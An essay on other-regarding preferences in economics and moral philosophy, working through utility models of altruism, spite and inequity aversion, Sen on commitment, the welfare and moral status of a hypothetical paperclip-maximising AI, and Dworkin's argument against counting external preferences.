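A person has an other-regarding preference if anybody else's share ever affects how she ranks the possible allocations. Suppose Ann gets $5 whatever happens, while Ben gets either $5 or nothing. If Ann is purely self-regarding, she doesn't mind which. If she is kind, she prefers that Ben get $5, and if she is spiteful, she prefers that he get nothing. Economists call both the kind and the spiteful preference other-regarding.

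Ann can care about Ben's share without letting it affect how she ranks her own options. Her function might be

*U*₁ = *u*₁(*x*₁) + *v*(*x*₂),

which economists call separable, because one part depends only on her share and the other only on his. When she buys groceries, nothing she puts in her basket changes what Ben gets, so *v*(*x*₂) stays constant and she buys exactly what she would buy if she cared only about herself. Her shopping therefore tells us nothing about whether she cares about Ben. It would be different if she wanted a large car only when Ben had one, since her ranking of cars would then depend on what was in his garage.

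### A fixed weight on somebody else

The simplest other-regarding function adds a fixed fraction of Ben's payoff to Ann's own:

*U*₁ = *x*₁ + *kx*₂.

If *k* = 0.5, a dollar for Ben is worth 50 cents to Ann, so she won't give him a dollar of her own. But she will if her employer triples the gift, because she loses $1 and values Ben's $3 at $1.50. In general, she makes a gift that costs her *c* and brings him *b* when *kb* > *c*. A negative *k* represents spite. With *k* = −0.5, she would pay a dollar to make Ben lose three.

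This function predicts that if Ann has $10 to divide, she will keep it all when *k* is below 1 and give it all away when *k* is above 1. A more realistic function gives more weight to a person's first few dollars than to the last few. If Ann maximises ln *x*₁ + *k* ln *x*₂, she gives 10*k*/(1 + *k*) dollars, which is $2 when *k* = 0.25 and $5 when *k* = 1.

The weight can apply to another person's welfare instead of their money. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, imagines a woman who ranks outcomes by her own welfare plus half of a certain man's. At first her welfare is 7 and his is 2, so her utility is 8. She would accept a fall in her welfare to 5 if his rose to 8, because her utility would rise to 9. But she would not accept a fall to 2 if his rose to 6, because her utility would fall to 5. Ng uses "welfare" to mean happiness, so her utility can rise while she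 becomes less happy.

### Disliking inequality

Some people give money to those who have less than they do but will also pay to bring down those who have more. No fixed weight can describe them, since *k* would have to be positive for the gift and negative for the attack. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, account for both kinds of behaviour with a dislike of unequal payoffs. For two people, their function is

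*U*₁ = *x*₁ − *α* max(*x*₂ − *x*₁, 0) − *β* max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0).

*α* measures how much Ann dislikes being behind Ben, and *β* how much she dislikes being ahead of him. "Max" means the larger of the two quantities in brackets, so at most one of the penalties applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (*β* ≤ *α*), and that *β* is at least 0 and less than 1. If *β* were 1, Ann would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce her lead over Ben, which they find very implausible.

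Now give Ann $10 to divide with Ben as she likes. Each dollar that she gives him costs her 1, but it narrows the gap between them by 2, because she has a dollar less and he has a dollar more. Narrowing the gap is worth 2*β* to her, so she gives if 2*β* > 1, that is, if *β* is more than one half. The algebra gives the same answer. If she keeps *x*₁, and this is at least $5, she is ahead by 2*x*₁ − 10, and

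*U*₁ = *x*₁ − *β*(2*x*₁ − 10) = (1 − 2*β*)*x*₁ + 10*β*.

Her utility rises with every dollar she keeps if *β* is below one half, but if *β* is above one half, it rises with every dollar she gives Ben until they have $5 each.

| Ann keeps | Ben gets | Ann's utility if *β* = 0.3 | Ann's utility if *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| $7 | $3 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| $5 | $5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

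She never gives more than $5, because she would then be poorer than Ben and *α* would apply. If *β* is exactly one half, she doesn't care how much she gives him, up to $5.

Fehr and Schmidt report that in a 1994 experiment of this kind, about 20% of the subjects gave nothing, about 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. The simple model cannot explain that 60% unless it is changed so that the dislike of being ahead grows faster than the gap. For example, if Ann's penalty is the square of the gap divided by 16, she does best to keep $7 and give $3. Her utility is then 7 − 1 = 6, compared with 5 for an equal split and 3.75 for keeping everything.

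The ultimatum game illustrates the effect of *α*. Ben proposes a division of the money, and Ann accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose Ben offers her $2 and would keep $8. If *α* = 1, accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4 to her and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects. A purely self-regarding person would take the $2, and so would anyone who put a positive weight on Ben's payoff, since rejecting would leave them both with less. In experiments, people frequently reject low offers, and most proposers offer between 40% and 50% of the money.

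Economists count these preferences as other-regarding because Ben's payoff affects Ann's ranking. But a preference can meet this definition and still be largely about oneself. Someone who minds being poorer than Ben cares about her own standing, and Fehr and Schmidt call this kind of inequity aversion "self-centered". Suppose Ann has $2 and two other people have $12 between them. In the model, she does not care whether they have $6 each or $4 and $8, because the gaps between her payoff and theirs add up to $8 in both cases. Someone who wanted equality for its own sake would care.

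### Utilities that depend on utilities

Ann may care about how well Ben's life is going by his own lights, and not just about his money. If he also cares about her in this way, each person's utility appears in the other's function. Let *a* and *b* stand for what Ann and Ben get from everything else. Then

*U*₁ = *a* + 0.5*U*₂
*U*₂ = *b* + 0.5*U*₁.

These look circular, but they are just two equations with two unknowns. Substituting the second into the first gives *U*₁ = *a* + 0.5*b* + 0.25*U*₁, and therefore

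*U*₁ = (4*a* + 2*b*)/3 and *U*₂ = (4*b* + 2*a*)/3.

If *a* = *b* = 3, both utilities equal 6. Ann gets 3 from her own life, 1.5 from Ben's, 0.75 from the part of Ben's utility that comes from hers, and so on, and these ever smaller amounts add up to 6. If Ben did not care about her, his utility would be 3 and hers 4.5.

The product of the two weights must be less than 1. If both weights were 1, each person's utility would have to be 3 higher than the other's, which is impossible. If both were 2, the equations would have a solution, but it would give two people who have good lives and love each other very much a utility of −3 each.

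We cannot tell from Ann's choices whether she cares about Ben's utility or only about *b*. Her solution can be written as *U*₁ = (4/3)(*a* + 0.5*b*), which ranks all outcomes in the same order as *a* + 0.5*b*. The two functions assign different numbers to the same outcome, 6 and 4.5 in the example, but Ann would make the same choices with either. The higher number means that she is better off only if the numbers measure her welfare as well as rank the outcomes.

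### What a gift does not reveal

Suppose Ann gives Ben $3 of her $10. The function with logarithms fits this choice if *k* = 3/7, and the function with the squared gap can also fit it. Ann may have wanted Ben to be better off, expected to feel guilty if she kept everything, or followed a rule that people share a windfall. A warm glow may be part of the reason. She may also be hoping that Ben will return the favour, in which case she is purely self-regarding and is taking a longer view of her own share.

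Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model does not explain why *α* and *β* are positive. They describe an experiment by Blount (1995) in which the offer in an ultimatum game came either from the other player or from a random device. Some people rejected unequal offers even from the device, but people required significantly more to accept when the other player made the offer. So *α* seems to partly measure resentment at how someone has treated them, not only dislike of the gap in payoffs.

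Selfish behaviour is just as hard to interpret. If two or more people compete to make Ann the best offer, the model predicts that she will get all the money, however much the bidders dislike inequality. A bidder who offers an equal split does not get one, because a rival offers Ann more. Someone who shares generously when she alone decides can therefore look entirely selfish in a market.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen criticised the practice of inferring self-interest from the existence of a utility function. Under the theory of revealed preference, if you choose *x* when you could have had *y*, you prefer *x*. It follows that everyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, even someone Sen calls a "raving altruist". Sen objected that a choice can be a compromise between several considerations, of which one's own welfare may be only one. He added that we can learn about people's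 preferences in other ways than by watching them choose.

### Sympathy and commitment

In Sen's account, a person acts from sympathy when other people's condition affects her own welfare, and from commitment when she chooses something she expects to leave her worse off than an available alternative would. A single utility function cannot represent this difference, so we need one function, *U*, for how Ann ranks the options and another, *W*, for how well off each would leave her. If she feels sympathy for Ben, her *W* rises when he does well. If she acts from commitment, she picks an option with a higher *U* but a lower *W* than the alternative, such as one that leaves her welfare at 5 when she could have had 7.

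Ng draws nearly the same distinction, but calls the effect on the agent's happiness "minding" and the additional effect on her ranking "concerning". Several economists had told him that mere concern is impossible, because anyone willing to give something up for another person must be happier for having done it. He answers with a story in which the Devil orders you to press one of two buttons within two seconds. If you press A, you go to a place of bliss where your happiness is 1,000 trillion units, and everybody else goes to hell. If you press B, you get 999 trillion and everybody else lives happily. You will forget this world either way, so you cannot feel guilty later. If you press neither, everyone goes to hell, including you.

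Ng expects most people to press B, even though it will leave them less happy. He has not tested this, but it is hard to disagree. The story also counters the egoist's suggestion that people help only to escape an unpleasant thought at the moment of choosing. Two seconds of discomfort could not outweigh a trillion units of happiness, and a person busy finding the right button would feel little discomfort anyway.

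Sympathy is harder to classify than commitment, because it can be either a feeling or a motive. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that Ann can be pleased at Ben's recovery even if she did nothing to bring it about. Her welfare has risen, but her sympathy doesn't explain any action. If she did help him, she may have expected to feel better afterwards without having helped for that reason. The philosopher Daniel Hausman reads Sen as holding that nobody acts from sympathy unless she expects to benefit, but Peacock notes that this doesn't settle whether the benefit is her goal.

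A person may also feel sick at torture, think it wrong, and know that she will feel much better once it stops. Stopping it then has both the highest *U* and the highest *W*, so we can't tell from these values whether she acted from sympathy or commitment. Peacock concludes that the difference lies in her reason for acting, not in how the act affects her welfare. This seems right, but it makes commitment much harder to observe, because an economist who looks only for sacrifices will miss people who acted from duty and also benefited.

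In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. One boy tells the other to choose, and is indignant when the other takes the large one. Asked what he would have done, he says he would have taken the small one. If he cared only about who ended up with which apple, he would have nothing to complain about, since he has the apple he would have chosen. In a chapter on the example, Peacock describes the boy as following a norm, presumably that whoever chooses should leave the better apple for the other. A utility function that depends only on the allocation can't describe him, because he feels differently about the same allocation depending on who chose it. The outcome would have to include who chose.

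The economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the example demonstrates commitment. His doubt is reasonable, since a boy who enjoys being polite more than he enjoys apples would lose nothing by taking the small apple.

### Is commitment against one's preferences?

Sen described commitment as counter-preferential choice, and Hausman objects to this use of "preference". He thinks economists should use the word only for the agent's total ranking, which already takes her duties into account. On that definition, someone who acts from commitment does what she prefers, and she prefers it partly because of her commitment.

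Sen and Hausman could agree completely about the woman who chose 5 for herself and 8 for the man over 7 for herself and 2 for him. Her own welfare is higher with 7, but she ranks the other outcome first and chooses it. She chose against her preference if "preference" means a ranking by her own welfare, but not if it means her total ranking, as it does for Hausman. Hausman's usage seems better for explaining what people do, because it keeps preferences connected with choices. But anyone who adopts it has to stop treating satisfied preferences as proof of welfare. The woman got what she preferred and ended up less happy, which is what Sen wanted economists to notice.

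Ng gives three reasons why a person's preference can differ from her welfare:

- **Ignorance.** She prefers one medical treatment to another because she has the wrong information about them, or she cannot foresee how it will turn out.
- **Concern for others.** She prefers an outcome that is worse for her because it is better for other people or for animals.
- **Irrationality.** She gives too little weight to her own future, or, in an example from the economist John Harsanyi, she feels compelled to wash her hands many times a day for no obvious reason.

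The list is useful because each kind of gap calls for a different response. Information can close the first, and treatment might close a gap due to compulsion, but a mother who knowingly gives up an easier life for her child has made no mistake. (Whether society should count her concern when it adds up everybody's utilities is a separate question.)

But Ng makes the list exhaustive by defining an irrational preference as any that departs from welfare for a reason other than ignorance or concern for others' welfare. He grants that some readers may question the term, but the problem seems to be more than terminological. A woman might give up some happiness to keep a distant river clean, although she knows that no person or animal will be better off for it. Her preference counts as irrational under Ng's definition, as does that of someone who refuses Nozick's experience machine because he wants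 to write a real novel. Perhaps they are irrational, but one would expect an argument for it, and the definition doesn't supply one. Ng's other two categories are easier to accept, even for people who don't think that welfare is happiness.

### Friends and shares

All the functions so far start with separate shares for Ann and Ben. Khalil and Marciano (2021), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, argue that this division between self and other works for self-interest and altruism but fails for what they call bonding. They identify three kinds of motive that involve bonding: friendship and community, mixtures of communal bonding with self-interest, and the desire for distinction and status. These preferences, they say, unify self and other, usually through ceremonies in which people exchange gifts or award prizes. Khalil (2022), in *Does Friendship Stem from Altruism?*, finds in Adam Smith a related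 distinction between sociality based on love and sociality based on interests. He puts altruism in the second group because an altruist is still concerned with satisfying somebody's interests.

A large weight on a friend's payoff cannot fully account for friendship, though Fehr and Schmidt allow for something like it when they say that people probably dislike inequality to a different degree with a friend than with a stranger in business. Suppose Ann takes the bus across town every Friday to have dinner with Ben. The only restaurant that both can reach is poor, so the meal is worth 4 to each of them, while each could have a meal worth 5 closer to home. If Ann puts a weight of *k* on Ben's payoff, dinner together is worth 4 + 4*k* to her and dinner apart is worth 5 + 5*k*. Dinner apart is worth more for every weight from zero upwards, so no amount of concern for Ben's dinner can explain why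 she makes the trip.

Ann wants to spend the evening with Ben, and this isn't a quantity of anything that either of them gets. We could raise her payoff from the shared dinner to include the pleasure of his company, but her preference would then look like an ordinary wish for a pleasant evening. She ought to be just as happy with an equally amusing stranger, or with an actor who could imitate Ben perfectly, and most friends would not be.

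A better answer is to add a term for the relationship itself:

*U*₁ = *x*₁ + *kx*₂ + *mr*,

where *r* is 1 if they spend the evening together and 0 if they do not, and *m* is how much that matters to her. With *k* = 0.8 and *m* = 3, dinner together is worth 10.2 and dinner apart is worth 9. A similar term can represent shared identity. A supporter who wants "us" to win the cup would not be content if the players won it for another club and were just as happy and well paid.

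Bonding can be written into a utility function, although it shows that a list of shares leaves something out. It does not show that the distinction between self-regarding and other-regarding preferences fails altogether. Ann's wish to be Ben's friend is about her own life, because a person's relations are part of her life. It is also about Ben's life, and the two parts cannot be separated, since nobody else can be Ben's friend on her behalf. It makes more sense to call this preference relational than to divide it into percentages of self and other. Status fits the relational category less well. A runner who wants the gold medal needs other people to honour him, but he also needs them to lose, and a wish to stand above others seems closer to concern for one's own standing than to friendship.

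The separate weights are needed even between friends. If Ben takes a job abroad, Ann may be sorry to lose their Fridays together and still hope he finds better company there than hers.

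## What can be done for an agent that wants nothing for itself?

Ann hopes that Ben will find good company abroad, but she also wants many things for herself. We can imagine an agent with no self-regarding preferences at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes about Clippy, an imaginary AI system familiar from debates about AI risk, whose only aim is to fill the universe with paperclips. Tomasik imagines aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible.

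Clippy wants wire, electricity and its own machinery in good repair, but only as means to making clips. If somebody offered to melt it down and make more clips from the metal than it could ever produce, Clippy would prefer that they did. It doesn't even want to come into existence for its own sake. If a workshop could either build Clippy or use the same steel to make more clips than Clippy ever would, then by Clippy's standards it should make the clips. Clippy's preference therefore passes every version of the persistence test, including the one in which the agent doesn't exist.

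### What it prefers and what is good for it

Carlsmith contrasts two ways of describing a set of beings. A preference list records how strongly an informed and reflective version of each agent would prefer each possible world. A welfare list records how good each world would be for each being. Written down, both are columns of names with numbers beside them, so it is easy to treat "Bob prefers X" and "X is better for Bob" as the same claim.

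In his example, Bob would rather his sister did not suffer, even if he never hears about it. Her suffering therefore lowers his entry on the preference list but doesn't change his entry on the welfare list.

We can fill in Clippy's line on the preference list by counting paperclips, but it is much harder to know what to write on the welfare list. With Bob, we would start from the things people ordinarily want for themselves, such as health, pleasure and friends, and then argue about which of them really matter. Clippy wants none of these as ends, and it makes paperclips neither for itself nor for anybody else. It wouldn't need the concept of self-interest to deal with us, either. It would need to know what we would trade or fight for, but not which of our preferences concerned our own good.

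The argument assumes that nothing is valuable independently of what agents would value on reflection. If so, whoever draws up the welfare list has to decide what belongs on it. People who believe in objective facts about welfare can say that Clippy's line has a correct entry, even if nobody can find it. But they still have to decide between a zero and a blank. A zero would mean that Clippy's life is neither good nor bad, whereas a blank would mean that Clippy, like a stone, has no life that could be either.

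### A present for Clippy

Someone who wants to be kind to Clippy could give it whatever she thinks makes a life go well, perhaps pleasure or knowledge, but Clippy would rather have wire for making paperclips. Carlsmith compares such a person to Johnny Appleseed offering apple trees to farmers who would rather have cherries.

Or she could give Clippy what it wants. He is drawn to this when he imagines a conscious Clippy that lies awake at night hoping for more paperclips, and he would gladly make a few that it would never know about. His sympathy fades as he takes away the consciousness and emotion, until only a sort of mobile factory is left. This makes him uneasy because the factory still seems to have the preference, which was supposed to be the reason for helping.

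Satisfying preferences could also require very large sacrifices. If enough paperclip-lovers lived in distant star systems, building paperclip factories instead of saving human lives might satisfy the most preferences, even though the paperclip-lovers would never find out. He is not willing to choose the factories. He concludes that benevolent people should admit that their help partly reflects their own ideas about what is worth having, but should still go a long way to help others on their own terms.

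In a later essay, Carlsmith says that other agents' preferences deserve some weight in themselves, and that we should help such agents on their own terms when doing so takes few resources. If a man woke up among peaceful creatures who used everything they had to make paperclips, and nobody was suffering, the right thing would probably be to leave them mostly alone. But Carlsmith also thinks that turning nearly all the resources we could ever reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste.

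This seems sensible as a policy, but it leaves open whether a few cheap paperclips would do Clippy any good. If they wouldn't, we need some other reason to make them.

### Does a paperclip benefit Clippy?

According to the simple desire-satisfaction theory, every new paperclip makes Clippy better off, and every new digit of pi does the same for the aliens. Tomasik says that a preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy everybody's preferences as far as possible, would care at least somewhat about the aliens' project. He grants that this may seem preposterous, but argues that we would care about the digits too if we were the aliens, and some human values seem no less absurd to him. This is a good reason not to laugh at the aliens, but it doesn't show that each digit makes their lives go better.

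The more careful theories differ on Clippy. Overvold's restriction excludes its preference, because paperclips can exist without Clippy. Barrett's theory excludes it too, since Clippy wants the clips for no one's sake. Von Kriegstein's scales seem to give the opposite result, because nobody could be more committed to a project than Clippy is. But those scales are meant for beings that can fare well or badly, and we can't use them to determine whether Clippy is one.

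In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) interprets the attraction that Heathwood requires as a disposition to have some positive affective state about the thing desired. Affective states include emotions, moods, and bodily feelings such as pains and itches. Many philosophers think that a company can literally want something that none of its employees wants. Without an affective requirement, the theory may therefore have to count companies as beings that can fare well or badly, even though, as Mogensen notes, we do not feel sympathy for them.

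On this account, the sleepless Clippy might benefit from paperclips, but the mobile factory could not. Consciousness may not be the dividing line, though. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Mogensen describes a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles per hour. She concentrates so hard on stopping the car that she may not feel her terror, and she only realises how frightened she was when she sees her nails dug into the wheel. He admits the example doesn't show that a being with no capacity for consciousness could be afraid.

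Parfit's problem about the stranger on the train applies even to the sleepless Clippy. In Parfit's example, a traveller meets a sick stranger and wants them to recover, and the stranger later does, without the traveller ever finding out. It is hard to believe that the recovery improves the traveller's life, and it is no easier to believe that Clippy's life improves when someone secretly makes a thousand paperclips on another planet.

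### Can we wrong something that we cannot harm?

Suppose, then, that nothing is good or bad for Clippy. It may seem to follow that we can do as we like with it. The philosophers David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum hold that only beings with interests have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. This explains why nobody owes anything to a stone. It also deals firmly with thermostats, to which Tomasik is tempted to give an extremely tiny weight. (He would still rather thwart ten million of them than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds.)

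But Clippy can plan, bargain and keep agreements, so it is less obvious that we cannot wrong it. Carlsmith is unusually open to the idea that we should tolerate and respect sophisticated agents even if they are not sentient. He thinks our concept of consciousness may not be clear enough to settle who matters morally. He imagines aliens who think humans don't matter because our minds lack some feature they value in their own.

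A more developed argument comes from Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*. He describes an agent called Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She acts on rational reflection, is reliable in judging what is worth doing, and understands her situation and the likely results of her actions. Nobody has manipulated her into having the values she has. Mogensen takes these conditions to be enough for autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. His argument then runs as follows:

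1. Artemis is autonomous.
2. She could meet all the conditions for autonomy without having any affective states.
3. Nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no affective states.
4. So there could be an autonomous agent with no welfare.
5. Some of our duties to autonomous agents come from respect for their autonomy, not from concern for their welfare.
6. So we could wrong Artemis even if we could neither harm nor benefit her.

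To defend step 2, Mogensen has to explain how Artemis's actions could make sense if she has no feelings about anything. He argues that Quinn's man with the radios is unintelligible because the man neither feels anything for the project nor believes it leads to something good. Mogensen thinks either the feeling or the belief would be enough to make sense of an action, and Artemis has beliefs about what is good.

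Step 5 rests on cases in which helping someone wrongs them. In the interview, Mogensen imagines that a person who is better with money hacks into his accounts and secretly invests his savings. He ends up richer and never notices, but most people would say that the hacker wronged him. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wonders whether Mogensen's autonomy matters only because he can also be better or worse off.

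Mogensen replies that respecting people's autonomy also covers what they want for others, not just letting them pursue what they believe is good for them. For example, it would be wrong to slip bits of meat too small for her to detect into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if she avoids meat only for the animals' sake and thinks her own life is worse for it.

The housemate example shows that an other-regarding preference can deserve respect for reasons unrelated to the agent's own good. But the housemate has welfare, so the example doesn't show that her preference would still deserve respect if she had none. To fill this gap, Mogensen borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers about "Vulcans", who are conscious and have intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers finds it monstrous to think that we could kill any number of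 Vulcans to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry, and Mogensen is inclined to agree.

Consciousness alone doesn't seem to explain this reaction. Mogensen doubts that a creature fixed to the sea floor would have any claim on us if its only experience were a faint brightness now and then. He thinks the Vulcans matter because they are autonomous. The argument contains little else to persuade people who feel no objection to killing Vulcans once they are sure that the Vulcans lose nothing by it.

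### How much depends on feeling

The weakest step is probably the third. Hedonists accept it, and so does anyone who follows Heathwood on attraction. Mogensen also argues, more generally, that what is good for someone can't leave her completely cold, and everything leaves Artemis cold. But some philosophers hold that knowledge or achievement is good for a person whatever she feels about it, and Artemis might know a great deal.

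Mogensen answers that Artemis may have only degrees of confidence, not full beliefs, in which case she might not know anything. This reply looks contrived, since we can easily imagine an equally unfeeling Artemis who does have full beliefs. Mogensen concedes that he can't raise such doubts about every supposed good.

If step 3 is false, Artemis still has moral status and has a second basis for it. But what we owe her depends on whether step 3 is true. Someone who asks us for money to buy food or medicine has some claim on our help. He doesn't have the same claim if he wants the money for his church, even if he cares more about the church than about eating. Mogensen infers that duties to help depend heavily on welfare, whereas respect for autonomy mostly forbids interference. If Artemis has no welfare, we should let her pursue her projects but need not contribute to them.

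It is doubtful whether Clippy is enough like Artemis to deserve this respect. It may produce clips without judging that they are worth producing, in which case it resembles the man with the radios. If it does judge that only paperclips matter, most of us would say it is badly wrong, whereas Artemis's judgements are reasonably accurate. That doesn't prove that Clippy lacks autonomy, because Mogensen offers his conditions as sufficient for autonomy, not necessary. Clippy's designers also chose its goal, which may count as manipulation, although parents shape their children's values too and Mogensen is unsure where to draw the line.

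He also leans towards thinking that autonomy requires consciousness, because conscious experience seems to be what makes our beliefs about the world rational. If he is right, the mobile factory is not autonomous, and the pi-computing aliens, whom Tomasik describes as conscious, are better candidates for autonomy.

Respect would in any case protect Clippy less than it protects most people. We would need its consent before destroying it, but we could get that consent by promising enough wire.

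### A person who wants everything for others

People sometimes come close to Clippy's pattern of preferences. Carlsmith says that, given a choice between a luxury cruise and a 5% better chance that humanity one day creates a utopia he will never see, he would ask for the better chance and be very annoyed to get the cruise. We can imagine a nurse in a refugee camp who would always choose this way, wanting her patients' needs to come first whenever they compete with her own comfort.

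Her line on the preference list would look similar to Clippy's, with patients in place of paperclips. But we could easily start her line on the welfare list. She gets cold and tired, a toothache is bad for her, and she can be lonely. A friend who brings her a blanket does her some good, even if she would rather he had given it to a patient. He then has to choose between what is best for her and what she most wants, which may be painful. Nobody faces that choice with Clippy, unless Clippy also has feelings.

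The nurse presumably wants her toothache to stop when stopping it would take nothing away from her patients. It is hard to imagine a person without even this kind of preference. Tomasik mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Such pain doesn't seem very bad to him, and he suspects that ordinary pain is bad partly because the sufferer wishes it would stop, perhaps without ever putting the wish into words. If so, a nurse who truly had no preference about her toothache might not be suffering from it. The nurse differs from Clippy because she has such wishes, however readily she sets them aside.

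A mouse may have few preferences beyond those about its own experience. Tomasik imagines a universe containing only a mouse in pain. The mouse has no concept of itself and never thinks "I wish this would stop", but its pain still matters to it. A real mouse may also want its young to be safe, but it has no preference about the state of a distant river or the number of paperclips in the universe. So a being can have a welfare but hardly any preferences about the wider world. Clippy is the opposite case, with a very strong preference about the number of paperclips and no clear welfare. Clippy could also trade or fight for its paperclips, while the mouse can do nothing to make anyone relieve its pain.

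## Should preferences about other people's lives count in social decisions?

The nurse in the refugee camp wants blankets to go to her patients. Suppose an official must divide blankets between her camp and another, and tries to satisfy as many preferences as he can, giving more weight to stronger ones. If he counts the nurse's preference, both it and her patients' own preference for warmth count in their favor. The patients in the other camp are just as cold, but their nurse thinks mostly about her holidays, so only their own preferences count in their favor. It is not obvious that they should get fewer blankets for that reason.

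On Dworkin's view, the official should ignore what the nurse wants for other people, because it is an external preference and not a personal one. Dworkin was worried about the shares of people whom nobody is generous to. Sobel's worry was that a generous person's own share would shrink if officials counted her generosity.

### Sarah's admirers

Dworkin developed the argument most fully in 1981, in an article on whether people have a right to pornography. Utilitarianism is attractive as a guide to public decisions, he begins, because a utilitarian official weighs everyone's preferences only by their strength, not by who holds them or whether they are admirable. Nobody would accept a constitution that counted the preferences of one citizen, Sarah, twice as much as anyone else's.

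Now suppose the constitution is neutral, but many people love Sarah and strongly want her preferences to count double. If officials count these wishes like any others, Sarah will get much more than she otherwise would. Her neighbours lose out just as they would if the constitution had favoured her by name.

Contempt can have the same kind of effect as love. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) quotes Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour this policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. If officials count his contempt, black applicants have to overcome other people's low opinion of them as well as the competition for places.

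### How much extra weight?

We can work out the size of the effect. Let *v*ⱼ be what person *j* gains from a policy, leaving aside anything he wants for others, and let *a*ᵢⱼ be the weight that person *i* puts on *j*'s gain. Then

*U*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ + Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over everybody except *i*. An official who counts every preference adds up these utilities. Each person's gain appears once in his own utility and again in the utility of everyone who cares about him. Collecting the terms gives

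total utility = Σ (1 + *c*ⱼ)*v*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is the sum of the weights that other people put on *j*, or the concern that *j* receives. (If officials do not count a being's own gain at all, the 1 disappears and only the concern is left.)

Suppose Ann would gain 10 from some public benefit and Ben would gain 12, but only one of them can have it. If we count only their own gains, Ben should get it. But if we also count the preferences of two bystanders who each put a weight of 0.2 on Ann's gain and none on Ben's, Ann's gain has a total weight of 1.4 and counts for 14, so the benefit goes to her instead.

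Bystanders who each care only a little can have a large effect if there are enough of them. If 1,000 people each put a weight of 0.001 on Sarah's gains, the concern she receives adds up to 1, and her gains count double. Concern can also be negative. If 1,000 people each put a weight of −0.001 on Ben's gains, his gains count for nothing. If 2,000 people do, his total weight is −1, and the official has to treat Ben's suffering as an improvement.

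Equal concern for everyone, such as general goodwill towards humanity, does not change the ranking of policies. If everybody receives the same concern *c*, total utility is (1 + *c*) times the sum of people's own gains, so the order stays the same as long as *c* is greater than −1. If the two bystanders cared as much about Ben as about Ann, Ann would count for 14 and Ben for 16.8. The problem arises when some people receive more concern than others.

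### Double counting or undercounting?

Dworkin had called this a form of double counting, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preference gets counted twice. Officials count Sarah's preferences once and her admirers' preferences once. If they threw out the admirers' wishes about Sarah, they would undercount the admirers and so fail to treat them as equals.

Dworkin replies that Hart would have a point if the admirers were casting votes. Someone who gives his only vote to Sarah has none left for himself, so he could complain of being cheated if officials threw it away. But reporting an extra preference to a utilitarian official doesn't weaken a person's other preferences. The formula shows this, since the concern a person gives to others doesn't reduce the weight on his own gain.

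That depends on how we measure utility, though. Suppose the official gives each person a fixed amount of influence to divide among everything they want, and an admirer gives 80% of his to his own interests and 20% to Sarah's. If the official ignores the 20%, the admirer has less influence than a selfish neighbour, and Hart's complaint is fair. The official could avoid this by restoring the admirer's own interests to full weight, which is in effect what Dworkin wants.

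Dworkin later said that "double counting" was meant to summarise his argument, not to make it. This seems wise, since the phrase is persuasive only to someone who already thinks an admirer's wish shouldn't add to Sarah's claim.

### The Nazi's preference

A utilitarian can say that he counts the admirers' wishes without agreeing with them. They are wrong to think that Sarah deserves more than other people, but they will be disappointed if she doesn't get more, and he counts that disappointment.

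Dworkin answers with the example of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews to have fewer, just because of who they are. A utilitarian can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a simple game, because nothing in his theory implies that either group is entitled to more. But he can't be neutral about the Nazi's preference, because he believes that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight. He must think that what the Nazi wants is unjust and that officials should oppose it. According to Dworkin, the utilitarian contradicts himself if he also tells officials to try as hard to satisfy this preference as any other.

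*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether this is a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference prevailed in the utilitarian sum, the justification would be that it satisfied the most preferences, which are grounds the Nazi rejects, and not that his theory was true. Chang also thinks "contradiction" may be too strong. A utilitarian can regard a political theory as false, try to talk people out of it, and still count their preferences for as long as they believe it. But his position is awkward, and Chang compares him to a political pollster, because the policies he recommends will depend on how popular the theories he rejects are.

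Dworkin's critics seem to be right about the logic, but his argument doesn't need the contradiction. The cold patients in the second camp can complain that they get fewer blankets because they are less loved, which is a complaint about equality whether or not the official is consistent. Dworkin asks anyone who thinks equality requires only that each preference be counted once to consider a ban on private homosexual relationships that passes the utilitarian test only because the majority finds them disgusting. If counting everyone's disgust treats homosexuals as equals, it is hard to see what this person could still object to in the ban. He could say that it restricts their liberty, but he already allows a balance of preferences to justify other restrictions.

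Hart thought such a ban would imply only that the minority were outnumbered, not that they were inferior. Dworkin agrees this would be true if the ban rested on, say, good evidence that homosexuality led to violent crime, which he finds incredible. Officials would then be telling the minority that their interests had to give way to other people's safety. But when the ban depends on disgust, the minority loses because others already despise how they live.

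Dworkin has no objection to people voting for the benefit of others, for example by supporting foreign aid, welfare programmes or conservation for later generations. Nor does he object to Hart's example of liberals with no personal stake in the matter who helped to repeal England's laws against homosexual relationships in 1967. He objects to treating people's desire for something on behalf of others as itself a reason why it is just. The reformers did not argue that the law should change because many heterosexuals wanted it to. Their case would have been just as good if hardly any had, although the reform would then have had no chance of passing.

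This distinction is easier to apply to an argument than to an election. A citizen can vote for foreign aid because poor people abroad need it, and an official can defend the policy on the same ground. But an official who knows only how people voted can't tell why they voted that way.

### Motives that cannot be separated

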